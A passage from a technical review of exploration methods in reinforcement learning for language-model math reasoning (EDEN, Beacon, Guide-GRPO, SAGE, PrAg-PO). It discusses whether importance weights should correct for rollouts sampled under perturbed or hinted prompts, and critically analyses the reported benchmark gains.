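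The view also has some theory behind it, beyond the first-order proof for rewards of 0 and 1. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derive the update with a group-mean baseline without assuming anything about where the samples came from. They start from the goal of raising the reward while staying close to the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, with a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. At the optimum, every pair of answers to $x$ satisfies

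$$r_1 - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1 \mid x)} = r_2 - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

This condition has to hold for any two answers, so a trainer can check it on whatever answers are available. If the trainer squares the violations, sums them over all pairs in a group and takes one gradient step from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the step is a multiple of the uncorrected update, $\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$, where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward.

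The derivation explains why it is sensible to compute the update on foreign samples, but it does not guarantee a good result. Yao and colleagues point out that a single step on a few samples can move the model away from the optimum if the samples cover the possible answers poorly. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics with outdated samples, training went almost equally well with and without importance weights, but it collapsed without clipping. As in the experiments of Arnal and colleagues, however, the outdated samples came from older copies of the model answering the same prompts.

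### How EDEN works

Liu and colleagues put this view into practice in EDEN ("Embedding-space Directional Exploration via anchored Noise"), a method they published in October 2026, though they do not argue for the view as a principle. EDEN uses the appended noisy embedding described earlier, and the anchor is the vocabulary embedding at the centre of the noise.

EDEN evaluates its exploratory inputs on the user's task before training starts. To build a bank of eight anchors, it shortlists 32 vocabulary tokens whose embeddings point in different directions, appends each one with noise to 200 training problems, and generates eight rollouts per problem. It selects the final eight mainly by the share of problems with at least one correct rollout, then by answer length, and then by the variety of the answers and of the reasoning.

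Each training step then goes as follows:

1. For every problem, the model writes 12 rollouts from the plain text and 4 from the text plus one extra embedding. The four share an anchor, which the trainer picks at random from the bank, and each gets its own Gaussian noise. At the larger noise setting, the noise turns the embedding about 10 degrees away from the anchor.
2. A checker gives each final answer 0 or 1, and the trainer computes advantages from all 16 rewards together.
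3. Across the batch of 128 problems, the trainer ranks the 512 perturbed rollouts by the absolute size of their advantages and keeps the top half. It keeps every ordinary rollout.
4. It halves the advantages of the perturbed rollouts that remain.
5. It removes the extra embedding, recomputes the probability of every token under the plain problem, and takes a clipped GRPO step.

Liu and colleagues state that they use no importance-sampling correction, but they do recognise the mismatch between the conditions of generation and update, and describe the halving as an allowance for it.

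Suppose that all 12 ordinary attempts at a problem fail and one of the four perturbed attempts succeeds. The success has an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, the largest possible in a group of 16, so the selection keeps it, and the trainer halves it to 1.94. Each failure gets −0.26. If all 16 attempts had failed, the model would have learned nothing from the problem. Instead, it learns to produce the successful solution in response to the plain problem. The selection favors rare failures as much as rare successes. If the other 15 attempts succeed, a single perturbed failure gets −3.87 before halving.

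The first-order proof applies to EDEN only approximately, because EDEN computes the baseline before it drops some rollouts and shrinks the advantages of others.

### How much it gained

Liu and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. GRPO and EDEN both used 16 rollouts per problem, and both were tested on plain problems with no extra embedding. Pass@1 is accuracy on one attempt, with the model always picking its most probable next token. Pass@8 and Pass@256 count a problem as solved if at least one of 8 or 256 sampled answers is right. AIME is an American competition for strong school students, with 30 problems in each year's test set.

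| Model and benchmarks | Measure | GRPO | EDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, two benchmarks, mean of three seeds | Pass@1 | 45.50 | 47.96 |
| | Pass@8 | 66.06 | 69.00 |
| 1.5B, six benchmarks | Pass@1 | 58.90 | 61.34 |
| | Pass@8 | 70.90 | 73.96 |
| 7B, six benchmarks | Pass@1 | 64.87 | 65.48 |
| | Pass@8 | 74.37 | 78.01 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | Pass@256 | 51.67 | 58.33 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | Pass@256 | 63.33 | 70.00 |

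EDEN is ahead in every row, though I would not read the 1.5B Pass@1 gain at face value.

Nearly three quarters of that gain comes from one benchmark, AMC, where the score rose from 53.01 to 63.86. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 83 problems, which would mean EDEN solved nine more. The six-benchmark average also leaves out AIME. With both AIME tests included, average Pass@1 rises only from 48.34 to 49.33, partly because EDEN solved two fewer AIME 2025 problems on the first attempt.

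Clipping also accounts for some of the difference. EDEN lets a successful token become 28% more probable before clipping stops it, while the GRPO baseline stops at 20%. With the 28% limit, plain GRPO scored 59.29 on Pass@1 and 71.87 on Pass@8 on the 1.5B model, about two points below EDEN on each.

The 7B model gains 0.6 points with one attempt and 3.6 with eight. Training seems to have expanded the set of problems the model can solve in repeated attempts more than it improved the answer a user gets by asking once. The AIME results fit this pattern but rest on few problems. The 1.5B model solved two more on each year's test, and the 7B model solved four more on the 2025 test and none on the 2024 test.

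The 0.5B result is the most reliable because EDEN beat GRPO with all three training seeds, and the standard deviations were below one point. Extra sampling does not explain EDEN's advantage, because plain GRPO with 32 rollouts per problem reached only 45.78 on Pass@1.

### Ablations as evidence of bias

If scoring against the user's task were enough, a poor exploratory input would only waste rollouts. The experiments on the 0.5B model can test this, because Liu and colleagues varied both how they built the extra embedding and how many rollouts they used in plain GRPO.

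| Training of the 0.5B model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 45.28 | 67.85 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 45.67 | 66.36 |
| EDEN | 47.95 | 69.01 |
| Anchors from the bank, no noise | 45.42 | 66.51 |
| Noise of the same size, no anchor | 43.39 | 65.45 |
| A new random anchor for every rollout | 43.86 | 65.81 |
| One random anchor throughout, mean of three draws | 46.37 | 67.78 |

Noise without an anchor scored 2.3 points below GRPO on Pass@1. Each group still contained 12 ordinary rollouts, and plain GRPO did almost as well with 8 as with 16. If the other four rollouts had merely been useless, the score should have dropped by only a fraction of a point. They harmed training even though the checker scored them by the same standard as the rest.

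Such damage is consistent with bias, but the experiment does not isolate bias as the cause. Random embeddings may have produced many garbled answers, which would have lowered the group's mean reward and changed the advantages of the ordinary rollouts. Cui and colleagues avoid that effect by computing a separate baseline for each prompt, because success rates can differ widely between prompts.

The amount of exploratory data matters too. With the selection step, each problem's update includes an average of two perturbed rollouts at half weight and 12 ordinary ones at full weight, so perturbed rollouts make up about 8% of the total weight. When Liu and colleagues removed the selection step, which raises the share to 14%, the gradients spiked repeatedly and average accuracy over four samples fell from 47.03 to 45.62, slightly below GRPO's 45.90. When they generated half the rollouts from perturbed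 inputs instead of a quarter, EDEN only matched GRPO. The share in that run would be about 20% if the selection and half weighting stayed the same.

They attribute the spikes to high-variance perturbed rollouts, and the weaker result at 50% to having fewer ordinary rollouts for a reliable signal. The second explanation can account for part of the loss. Cutting plain GRPO from 16 rollouts to 8 lowered the same accuracy measure by 0.6 points, while EDEN had led by 1.1 points. Bias could account for the rest, but so could chance, since these differences are not much larger than the variation between seeds.

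It is also unclear how much the selection step contributes on the larger models. By the end of training on the 1.5B model, 53% of EDEN's groups had uniform rewards, so 53% of the perturbed rollouts had an advantage of zero. A filter that discards half of the perturbed rollouts would then remove only ones that had no influence. At that stage, only the halving of advantages and the small number of perturbed rollouts limited their effect.

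### The case against correcting

EDEN leaves out importance weights without much argument. Kim and No (2026) explicitly defend leaving them out in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*. Their method changes the first word or word fragment of the answer. A model usually opens a mathematical solution with one of a few words, such as "To" or "First". On grade-school problems, a 7B model gave its most likely opening a mean probability of 0.653 and its twentieth most likely 0.000013. When Kim and No forced each opening in turn, accuracy was 87.69% with the most likely and 85.41% with the twentieth.

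Their method picks four of the 20 most likely openings at random and divides the rollouts equally among them, so each of the 20 has a 5% chance of starting any given rollout. A full correction would multiply the advantage by the opening's natural probability divided by 0.05. With the mean probabilities above, that factor is about 13 for the most likely opening and 0.00026 for the twentieth, so a correct solution with the rare opening would count about 1/50,000 as much as one with the usual opening. As Kim and No argue, this would pull the model back towards the narrow behavior that the exploration was meant to broaden.

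Without weights, the method raised average Pass@1 across four harder benchmarks by 3.1 to 5.1 points for three models, each trained with three seeds. Gradients were somewhat larger than under GRPO, but Kim and No observed neither spikes nor collapse.

This supports the uncorrected update, but in a milder case than EDEN's. The forced opening stays in the answer during the update, and the model samples every later token from its own distribution given that opening, so only one token comes from a foreign distribution. When Kim and No excluded that token from the update on a 3B model, Pass@1 was 85.75, compared with 84.61 for GRPO with the same exclusion and 86.28 for the full method. Most of the gain therefore did not require the model to learn the unusual openings directly. EDEN, by contrast, removes its extra embedding before the update, so every token in the answer, up to 2,560, comes from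 a distribution that the plain problem does not reproduce.

The closest published test of importance weights on noisy rollouts is evidence against this view. In *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) add noise to the model's parameters while it generates, then update the clean model, giving each token a capped importance weight. Adding these weights raised average Pass@256 from 74.33% to 76.94%. Plain GRPO scored 74.7% in another of their comparisons, which suggests that noise without the weights gained little or nothing at 256 samples. However, Bai and colleagues also describe the uncorrected version as ahead of GRPO from 16 samples upward.

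Capped weights for each token are a much gentler correction than the one Kim and No reject, and they evidently left enough exploration to be useful. That result involved noise in the model's weights rather than in the prompt, so it may not carry over to EDEN. Still, it undermines the assumption that any correction must cancel the benefit of exploring. Correction may be more urgent when the prompt carries more information. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) report in *Off-Context GRPO* that uncorrected training is unstable when the exploratory prompt contains hints.

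### Favorable conditions

EDEN tests this view in a setting where it is most likely to hold. Embedding noise adds no competing instruction that a rollout could satisfy instead of the user's. Mathematics problems also have answers that a program can check, and pass-or-fail rewards prevent an answer with partial credit from displacing the best one.

Even here, the reward covers only the final answer. Liu and colleagues print several solutions to a problem about when $n+2$ divides $3(n+3)(n^2+9)$. One solution from the EDEN-trained model includes the claim that $k$ must divide $kx+1$, followed immediately by the statement that the remainder is 1, yet it reaches the correct total of 49. A solution from the GRPO-trained model also contains a faulty step, so noise may not have caused the EDEN model's error. But if an exploratory input did encourage careless reasoning that ended in correct answers,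 this reward would reinforce that reasoning under the user's prompt.

Liu and colleagues do not report how far the perturbed rollouts depart from what the model would write for the plain problem. They could have measured this without further rollouts, because the sampler computes each token's probability under the perturbed input and the update computes it under the plain one, which gives the ratio. The closest evidence they provide is a comparison of wording on 28 problems before training. Correct perturbed solutions were spread about 1.6 times as widely as correct ordinary ones in the four-token sequences they used. The perturbed solutions evidently read differently, but the comparison does not show how improbable they were under the plain problem.

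Temperature adds to the mismatch early in training. EDEN samples its perturbed rollouts at a temperature of 0.2 at first and raises it to 1.0 over the first 200 to 400 steps, so during that period they would differ from ordinary rollouts even without the extra embedding. When Liu and colleagues removed this schedule on the 0.5B model, training diverged and accuracy fell to zero.

They also do not report results for EDEN with importance weights. Halving every perturbed advantage does not replace them, because it shrinks the useful signal and the bias by the same factor. Weights would distinguish a solution the model might plausibly have written for the plain problem from one that only the noise made likely. If EDEN with capped token weights did at least as well as the original, its gains would not depend on ignoring the mismatch. If it did no better than GRPO, Kim and No's argument would also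 apply to noisy prompts, and the bias would be part of why the method works.

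## The view that samples must be reweighted to the user's prompt

EDEN's perturbed rollouts show what the model writes when a noisy embedding follows the problem, but no user will ever send that embedding. The standard remedy in off-policy estimation, which judges one policy from data that another produced, is to weight each answer $y$ by $p(y)/q(y)$, its probability under the user's prompt divided by its probability under the perturbed prompt. This importance weight is the only weight $w$ that makes the weighted average of every quantity $f$ match its average under the user's prompt. To see why, let $f$ be 1 for one answer $y$ and 0 for every other. The weighted average is then $q(y)\,w(y)$ and the target is $p(y)$, so $w(y)$ has to be $p(y)/q(y)$.

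Engineers already worry about mismatches much smaller than those a hint can cause. The software that generates rollouts and the software that computes gradients often use different numerical routines, so the same model with the same prompt gets slightly different probabilities in each. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) treats even that difference as a source of bias in the policy gradient and derives a bound on it.

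The same paper points out that a softmax with finite logits gives every token a nonzero probability. The exploratory prompt can therefore produce any response the user's prompt can, unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. But as with the rare hook, an important answer can still be absent from most batches.

### What a token's ratio leaves out

A token's own ratio corrects for how likely the model is to choose that token, but not for how often the model reaches that point in the text, as the microwave example showed. *Li2SAO* (2026) shows that correcting for both requires multiplying the ratios up to that point. If the reward comes only at the end, the update also depends on how likely the model is to succeed afterwards, so the product must include the ratios of the remaining tokens, which makes it the weight of the whole rollout.

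That last correction is easy to overlook. The earlier example assumed that the arm, once at the door, pushes hard enough equally often under both prompts. Suppose instead that it does so 30% of the time under the user's prompt and 90% under the exploratory one. The first step's ratio (1% / 50% = 0.02) still corrects for how often the arm chooses the door. But the sampled rollouts then succeed 90% of the time, so the update credits that choice with three times the success rate it would have under the user's prompt.

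Practitioners use token ratios anyway, to avoid the curse of horizon. As Yao and colleagues note, classical theory still guarantees improvement if the two policies are close enough, but they are not close when a hint raises the probability of a choice from 1% to 50%.

### Keeping the weights under control

Self-normalization divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights instead of by the number of samples. In the earlier example, the arm always closes the microwave, and a hook has a weight of 9 and a push a weight of 1/9. Eight exploratory attempts with one hook give an ordinary weighted success rate of 122%, and eight with no hook give 11%. The self-normalized estimate is 100% in both cases. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a method for training with safety interventions, uses an estimator of this type, which lowers variance but adds a bias of order $1/n$.

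That bias can matter in small groups. If the success rate is 1% under the user's prompt and 50% under the exploratory prompt, the self-normalized estimate from eight exploratory attempts averages 1.7% instead of 1%. This is partly because the estimate is 100% when all eight attempts succeed, while the ordinary weighted estimate would be 2%.

Truncation replaces $p/q$ with $\min(p/q,\ C)$ for some cap $C$. Take an answer with probability $p = 0.05$ under the user's prompt and $q = 0.001$ under the exploratory one, and hence a weight of 50. A cap of 5 has these effects:

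- The answer's contribution to the second moment of the weights falls from $0.001 \times 50^2 = 2.5$ to $0.001 \times 5^2 = 0.025$.
- Its expected share of the weighted sample falls from 0.05 to 0.005, so 0.045 of its probability goes missing.

Suppose the trainer wants to estimate that share, 0.05, from $n$ exploratory samples. The mean squared error is about $2.4975/n$ without a cap and $0.024975/n + 0.045^2$ with it. The cap gives the smaller error below about 1,220 samples. With 16 samples, the typical error is 0.40 without the cap and 0.06 with it.

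A cap is still not always safe when groups are small. Variance averages out over a training run, but the cap's bias has the same sign in every batch, because the cap always undercounts what the user's prompt favors and the exploratory prompt does not. The capped estimate is also not very accurate here. Sixteen samples from the user's own prompt would have a typical error of 0.054, and with 12 or more samples, ordinary sampling has a lower error than both weighted versions.

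The cap can also be seen as interpolating between the two views. Since $q \cdot \min(p/q,\ C) = \min(p,\ Cq)$, a very high cap gives the full correction. A cap low enough to bind on every sample gives them all the same weight, which is the uncorrected update with a different learning rate. An intermediate cap lowers large weights but never raises small ones, so a success that the user's prompt rarely produces still gets little weight.

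Mixing in the user's own prompt limits the weights without any bias. If a share $\alpha$ of the rollouts comes from the user's prompt, the sampler as a whole is $m = \alpha p + (1-\alpha)q$, and

$$\frac{p(y)}{m(y)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

EDEN draws 12 of its 16 rollouts from the plain problem, so $\alpha = 3/4$ and no weight could exceed 4/3. The answer that had a weight of 50 would now have a weight of 1.32. Coverage is no longer an issue, and the only extra computation is each rollout's probability under both prompts.

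The bound holds for whole rollouts of any length, but it only partly escapes the curse of horizon. Over 1,000 tokens, a KL divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 10, so a typical exploratory rollout is about $e^{10}$ times less likely under the user's prompt than under the prompt that produced it. Its mixture weight is then about 0.0002, while the plain rollouts have weights of almost exactly 4/3. The estimate is stable, but the exploratory rollouts hardly affect it, so the result is in effect ordinary training with the 12 plain rollouts.

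### Hints that stay in the denominator

*Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction token by token in a model that answers questions about images. The model can write Python code to crop or rotate an image or to do calculations. It makes eight attempts at each question. If all eight fail, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, tries to solve the question with code. If its solution is correct, it extracts a hint from it. The hint is a numbered list of steps with the intermediate result each should produce, but it leaves out the final answer. The smaller model then makes eight more attempts with the hint, and these replace the failed group.

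The hint $h$ then stays in the denominator of the probability ratio and disappears from the numerator:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, h,\, y_{<t})}.$$

Before the first step, this is the token's importance weight. The trainer clips it at 0.2 on either side, as it does for ordinary rollouts.

About 40% of the groups in which every attempt had failed gave a usable signal after the hint. Wang and colleagues also tested the hints with and without their other main change, a reward that gives only partial credit to a correct answer that used code if another attempt in the group succeeded without code.

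| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Accuracy on 13 benchmarks | Accuracy on 5 benchmarks, mean of 5 evaluation runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.91 | 52.02 |
| GRPO | 57.10 | 52.25 |
| GRPO with hints | 57.62 | 52.94 |
| GRPO with the new reward | 57.75 | 53.25 |
| GRPO with both | 58.98 | 53.53 |

The models had no hints during these tests, so some of what they learned with hints carried over to the user's prompt. The size of the gain is less certain. With the new reward in place, hints add 1.2 points on the 13 benchmarks but only 0.3 on the five with repeated runs. No run keeps the hints while changing the ratio, so we can't tell from the table whether the importance weight helped.

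Wang and colleagues did not vary the ratio itself, relying instead on *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025), which did. Its method, Guide-GRPO, also gives hints only after every plain attempt at a problem has failed. Training became unstable when the update was left uncorrected, with the hint missing from the denominator as well as the numerator. Agrawal and colleagues saw the same with hints. This is the most direct evidence for reweighting when the exploratory prompt carries real information, although Nath and colleagues compare rewards during training and give no benchmark scores for the unstable version.

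Guide-GRPO raised the average score of a 7B model on seven mathematics benchmarks from 49.34 to 51.03 with one attempt and from 67.06 to 70.15 with sixteen. A 32B model gained 3.4 points with one attempt, but the 7B model with a longer context gained only 0.3. Giving hints on every problem lowered the 7B model's score to 40.97, barely above the 38.43 it had before training, so weighting evidently did not make unlimited hints harmless. But the weights are only approximate, because they apply token by token and Nath and colleagues rescale them by a factor that shrinks as the ratio grows, to strengthen the signal from unlikely tokens.

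The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiment because one of its lemmas is false in general. According to that lemma, the gradient of a rollout's log-probability under the hinted prompt equals the gradient under the plain prompt times the importance weight, so the two always point the same way. But the weight changes only how much a rollout counts, not the direction of its gradient, and the log-probability can depend on different parts of the network under the two prompts.

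### Clipping a ratio that starts away from one

Nath and colleagues also found that clipping the corrected ratio made Guide-GRPO's training diverge after about 50 steps, so they removed the clip. Beacon kept the clip and trained well past that point, since one pass through its 15,709 training problems in batches of 128 takes about 123 steps. Neither paper explains the difference.

As noted earlier, a ratio with different prompts in its numerator and denominator can start outside the clipping limits. To see how this affects the update, suppose the arm has four possible outcomes, each with its own logit, and the baseline is the exploratory success rate of 52%. The last three columns give the expected first update to each logit under the user's prompt.

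| Outcome | $p$ | $q$ | Starting ratio | Full weights | Weights and clipping | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks the handle, succeeds | 8% | 2% | 4 | +0.073 | +0.037 | +0.010 |
| Pushes the door, succeeds | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | +0.009 | +0.009 | +0.240 |
| Grasps the mug, fails | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | −0.081 | −0.051 | −0.104 |
| Pushes the wrong spot, fails | 1% | 28% | 0.036 | −0.001 | +0.005 | −0.146 |

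The clip removes successes whose ratio is already above 1.2, such as the hook, and failures whose ratio is already below 0.8, such as the misplaced push. Unlikely successes, such as the well-aimed push, stay but with little weight, in this case 0.02.

The hook and the misplaced push now contribute no gradients of their own. Their probabilities rise only because the update lowers the probability of grasping the mug and the total must stay at one, so both rise by the same proportion. The update no longer distinguishes the action that works from the one that does not.

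The imbalance in the table may explain the divergence better than the cause Nath and colleagues propose, which is that the clip inflates small ratios. Clipping removes successes with large weights but keeps failures with large weights, and there is no limit on how heavily those failures can count. The clip does inflate small ratios in the value of the objective, but the gradient is zero for a failure below the lower limit.

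Bai and colleagues, who add noise to the model's weights instead of changing the prompt, avoid the problem by keeping correction and clipping apart:

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{noisy}}(y_t)},\ C\right) \times \big(\text{the usual clipped term, with the clean policy in both places}\big).$$

The first factor accounts for the noisy sampler. The ratio inside the second compares the clean policy with its earlier version, so it starts at one and clipping applies only to changes made by training. The same separation would work for a hint. The capped weight would compare the old policy with and without the hint, and the clipped ratio would use the plain prompt in both its numerator and denominator.

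Bai and colleagues gained 2.6 points of Pass@256 from the weights, the clearest measured benefit so far of correcting exploratory samples. The weights made almost no difference to ordinary GRPO, where the sampler and the trained policy are the same, as one would expect if they correct a mismatch between the two. But the exploration itself seems to help users who sample many answers more than those who ask once. On a 4B model, noisy training raised average Pass@256 from 72.0% to 72.5% and lowered Pass@1 from 33.8% to 31.9%.

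The amount of noise mattered about as much as the correction. Bai and colleagues had the model write two trial answers first and increased the noise when these were confident and similar. This raised average Pass@256 from 77.1% with fixed noise to 79.5%. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) replaces such a schedule with noise based on a learned Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives.

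### Judging actions the sampler did not take

Importance weights cannot show what would have happened if the sampler had taken actions it never tried. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, add expert judgement to supply some of this missing information. In their medical example, testing a new treatment policy on patients may be unsafe, so an expert supplements the records of what doctors did with estimates of what would have happened after a different treatment.

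Adding these annotations as extra data points gives wrong estimates of a policy's value. Suppose two kinds of patient are equally common and, whatever the treatment, the first kind has an outcome of 1 and the second an outcome of 0. Every policy is then worth 0.5. If the data contain one patient of each kind, and the analyst adds an expert's annotation of an untried treatment for the first patient as a new case, the first kind appears twice and the second once, so the estimate becomes 2/3.

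Tang and Wiens instead split each recorded case. The observed action and its annotated alternatives share a total weight of one, so the mix of patients stays as it was. They then compute the importance ratio against an augmented policy, which gives the probability that the data contain information about an action from either source. The estimate is unbiased if two conditions hold:

- The annotations are right on average.
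- Every action that the new policy might take has some chance of appearing, as an observation or as an annotation.

Tang and Wiens prove that the estimate's variance cannot exceed that of ordinary importance sampling if three further conditions hold: every alternative has an annotation, all actions share the weight equally, and annotations are as noisy as real outcomes. The doctor's choice of action then no longer adds randomness to the estimate. If some annotations are missing, the weights vary from case to case and the variance can rise. Filling the gaps with a model's predictions can lower it again but introduces some bias.

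In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the typical error was 0.113 with ordinary importance sampling, 0.128 when annotations were added as extra data, and 0.013 when they were weighted correctly. The last figure is for annotations that predict what would happen if the new policy took over after the alternative treatment. With annotations based on doctors carrying on as before, the error was 0.070, and a correction estimated from the data reduced it to 0.028.

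The closest equivalent for a language model would be to stop a hinted solution partway, remove the hint and have the model complete it several times. The share of correct completions would estimate how promising the partial solution is under the user's prompt, which a token ratio does not correct for. This would require extra rollouts. Tang and Wiens evaluate fixed policies rather than train them, so their guarantees would not automatically carry over to training.

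Their patient example also applies to methods that offer hints only on hard problems. A rollout's weight corrects how often each answer appears for a given problem, but not how often each problem contributes to training, which changes when a trainer adds hinted groups for only some problems.

### The reply that the weights are unnecessary

Yao and colleagues dispute that group-based training needs the weights at all. With unlimited samples that cover every answer, the squared loss in their derivation has its minimum at

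$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The sampler does not appear in the solution. Suppose the user's prompt produces a success 1% of the time and $\tau = 0.25$. The odds of success are then multiplied by $e^4 \approx 55$, and the solution has a success rate of about 36%, whichever prompt supplied the examples. A hint would make it much easier to find the one success needed for comparison and would not change the target.

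This is a real exception to the claim that only importance weights work. That claim is about estimating the gradient of expected reward, whereas this loss comes from a different objective, which penalizes moving away from the old policy. But the training algorithm takes only one gradient step on each loss before setting up a new one, and the result of a single step does depend on the sampler. Yao and colleagues themselves give an example with graded rewards in which training settles on the second-best answer, as in the similar case earlier.

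They propose limiting how far each update moves the policy and choosing the training data deliberately. In the experiments where clipping mattered and the weights did not, the clipping limits could also be much looser than usual. Limits that let a token's probability fall by 60% or triple sped up training without destabilizing it, except when all the data came from the initial model. Dropping some of the failures or giving high-reward answers more weight also worked well, even though both break the assumptions of the policy gradient.

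The derivation extends to exploratory prompts, provided that the reward measures success at the user's task and every probability in the loss is conditional on the user's prompt. The second condition is easy to break in code. An algorithm from the Kimi team, which Yao and colleagues reinterpret in these terms, penalizes the squared difference between the new and old log-probabilities of each answer. If a trainer reuses the log-probabilities stored when the answers were sampled with a hint, the penalty pulls the model's behavior without the hint towards its behavior with the hint, whatever the reward.

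The experiments extend less well to samples drawn with a hint. Their samples came from older versions of the model answering the same prompt, where most ratios are probably near one and removing them changes little. With a hint, the ratios can be 0.02 or 4. Yao and colleagues' clip also limits movement only when the user's prompt is in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, and Nath and colleagues found that version unstable with hints.

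Their advice to choose the data may be the more useful part for exploratory prompts. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores hints partly by how much the correct solutions depend on them. A hint to try factoring suggests something the model might have thought of itself, while a hint that supplies the factors does the crucial step for it. Solutions that rely on the second kind of hint are unlikely to help once the hint is removed. Hints of the first kind should also keep $q$ closer to $p$, which makes it matter less whether the trainer corrects for the difference.

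## The view that each sample should train the prompt that produced it

Hints cause trouble in the probability ratio because the model writes under one prompt and the trainer computes probabilities under another. A trainer can avoid this by using the same prompt for both. If a solution came from the hinted question, the trainer changes its probability after the hinted question and does not use the bare question at all. The update is then the ordinary policy gradient for the exploratory prompt,

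$$\nabla_\theta J_q = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[(R(y,x)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid z)\big].$$

If each sample trains the prompt that produced it, the samples come from the distribution that the update changes, so they need no importance weights to correct for a different prompt. The ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's starts at one, and clipping removes the incentive to move it far from there, as it normally does.

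However, no user sends $z$. To first order, a small step along this gradient changes the user's expected reward by

$$\Delta J_p \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta J_p \cdot \nabla_\theta J_q,$$

which is positive when success on the two prompts depends on the same weights in the same way. If each prompt had logits of its own, the product would be zero and the user would gain nothing. The trainer has replaced a statistical problem with a bet that what the model learns under $z$ will generalize to $x$.

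Even partial transfer can be enough to give ordinary training on the user's prompt a more frequent signal. Suppose the model succeeds 1% of the time under the user's prompt and 50% under the exploratory one, and that the log-odds of success under each prompt are the sum of a shared weight and a weight specific to that prompt. Training on the exploratory prompt changes its two weights equally. Raising success under that prompt to 90% multiplies its odds by nine. Half the change in log-odds is in the shared weight, so the odds under the user's prompt triple and its success rate rises to 2.9%. The share of groups of eight samples with mixed outcomes then rises from 7.7% to 21%, so ordinary training on the user's prompt gets a signal almost three times as often.

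### Hints only after failure

SAGE, the self-hinting method of Liao and colleagues, makes use of this by returning to the bare question whenever it can. For each training question:

1. The model attempts the bare question, usually eight times. If any attempt succeeds, the trainer takes an ordinary GRPO step.
2. If all fail, a recent copy of the model reads a reference solution and writes a minimal hint. The model tries again with the hint after the question.
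3. If those attempts fail too, the model gets a more specific hint, and then a detailed one. The trainer keeps the first group that contains a success.
4. The trainer computes advantages within that group and updates the model under the question and the hint together.

Throwing away the failed groups does not bias the update. Their advantages are all zero, and the experiments used no KL penalty, so these groups would have contributed nothing.

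In one example, the problem is to find the sum of all bases $b > 9$ in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. The minimal hint is to rewrite both numerals in terms of $b$. The detailed hint gives the results, $b+7$ and $9b+7$, and suggests subtracting $9(b+7)$ from the second to eliminate $b$. The model still has to calculate the difference, −56, list its divisors and arrive at 70.

With a softmax, the push on a chosen token's logit is its advantage times one minus its probability. If the hint makes the subtraction 99% likely, the advantage for that step is multiplied by only 0.01. Under the bare question, where the same step might have a probability of 1%, it would be multiplied by 0.99. Training with the hint therefore mostly reinforces what the model does after the subtraction, and does little to reinforce the choice to subtract.

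All attempts in a group share one hint. Liao and colleagues justify this with an inequality that instead supports giving each attempt its own hint. Suppose two hints are equally common and lead to success rates of 10% and 90%. If the attempts in a group share a hint, 57% of groups contain both successes and failures. If each attempt draws its own hint, it has a 50% chance of success, and 99.2% of groups are mixed. The better reason for sharing is that the baseline no longer has a clear meaning when a group contains several prompts, an objection Liao and colleagues raise against a rival method.

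The models had no hints when Liao and colleagues tested them on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 41.1 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.8 | 68.7 | 70.0 |

The result for Llama is the most convincing because it includes a gain of 4.2 points on a benchmark with 500 problems. About 90% of Qwen3's gain comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2025. SAGE also took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO on the 7B model, and Liao and colleagues do not report a GRPO run of the same length. A faster version, which chooses the hint level from a question's success rate in the previous epoch, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO. It beat GRPO by 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points on the three models.

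SAGE mixes hinted and bare questions, so these scores do not isolate transfer. For a better test, Liao and colleagues also trained Qwen3 on 4,500 very hard problems on which unhinted training had stalled, with a medium-strength hint on every problem, so no update used a bare question. The score on unhinted tests rose from 53.3 to 58.3, compared with 54.1 after training without hints. Full SAGE reached 59.2, or 56.5 when the loss left out the hint.

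Some of that five-point gain may have come from shorter answers. These tests cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, so a model that learned to finish sooner would score higher without reasoning any better. The untrained model scored 53.3 with that limit and 65.8 with a limit of 8,192.

The score was 2.0 points higher when the current model wrote the hints than when training rotated through ten hints per problem that the initial model had written in advance. A fixed hint can become too strong as the model improves.

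### Averaging over templates

The same approach can vary the instructions around a question without revealing anything about the answer. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) train small mathematics models with 13 or 35 templates, fixed texts that surround each question. Depending on the template, the model is told to reason in free form, put its reasoning between tags, or add a section that checks the work. The trainer picks a template at random for each question, generates eight rollouts with it and updates the model under that same template.

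The reward has one part for a correct final answer, which is what the user wants, and another for following the sampled template's format. In use, the model receives only its default template.

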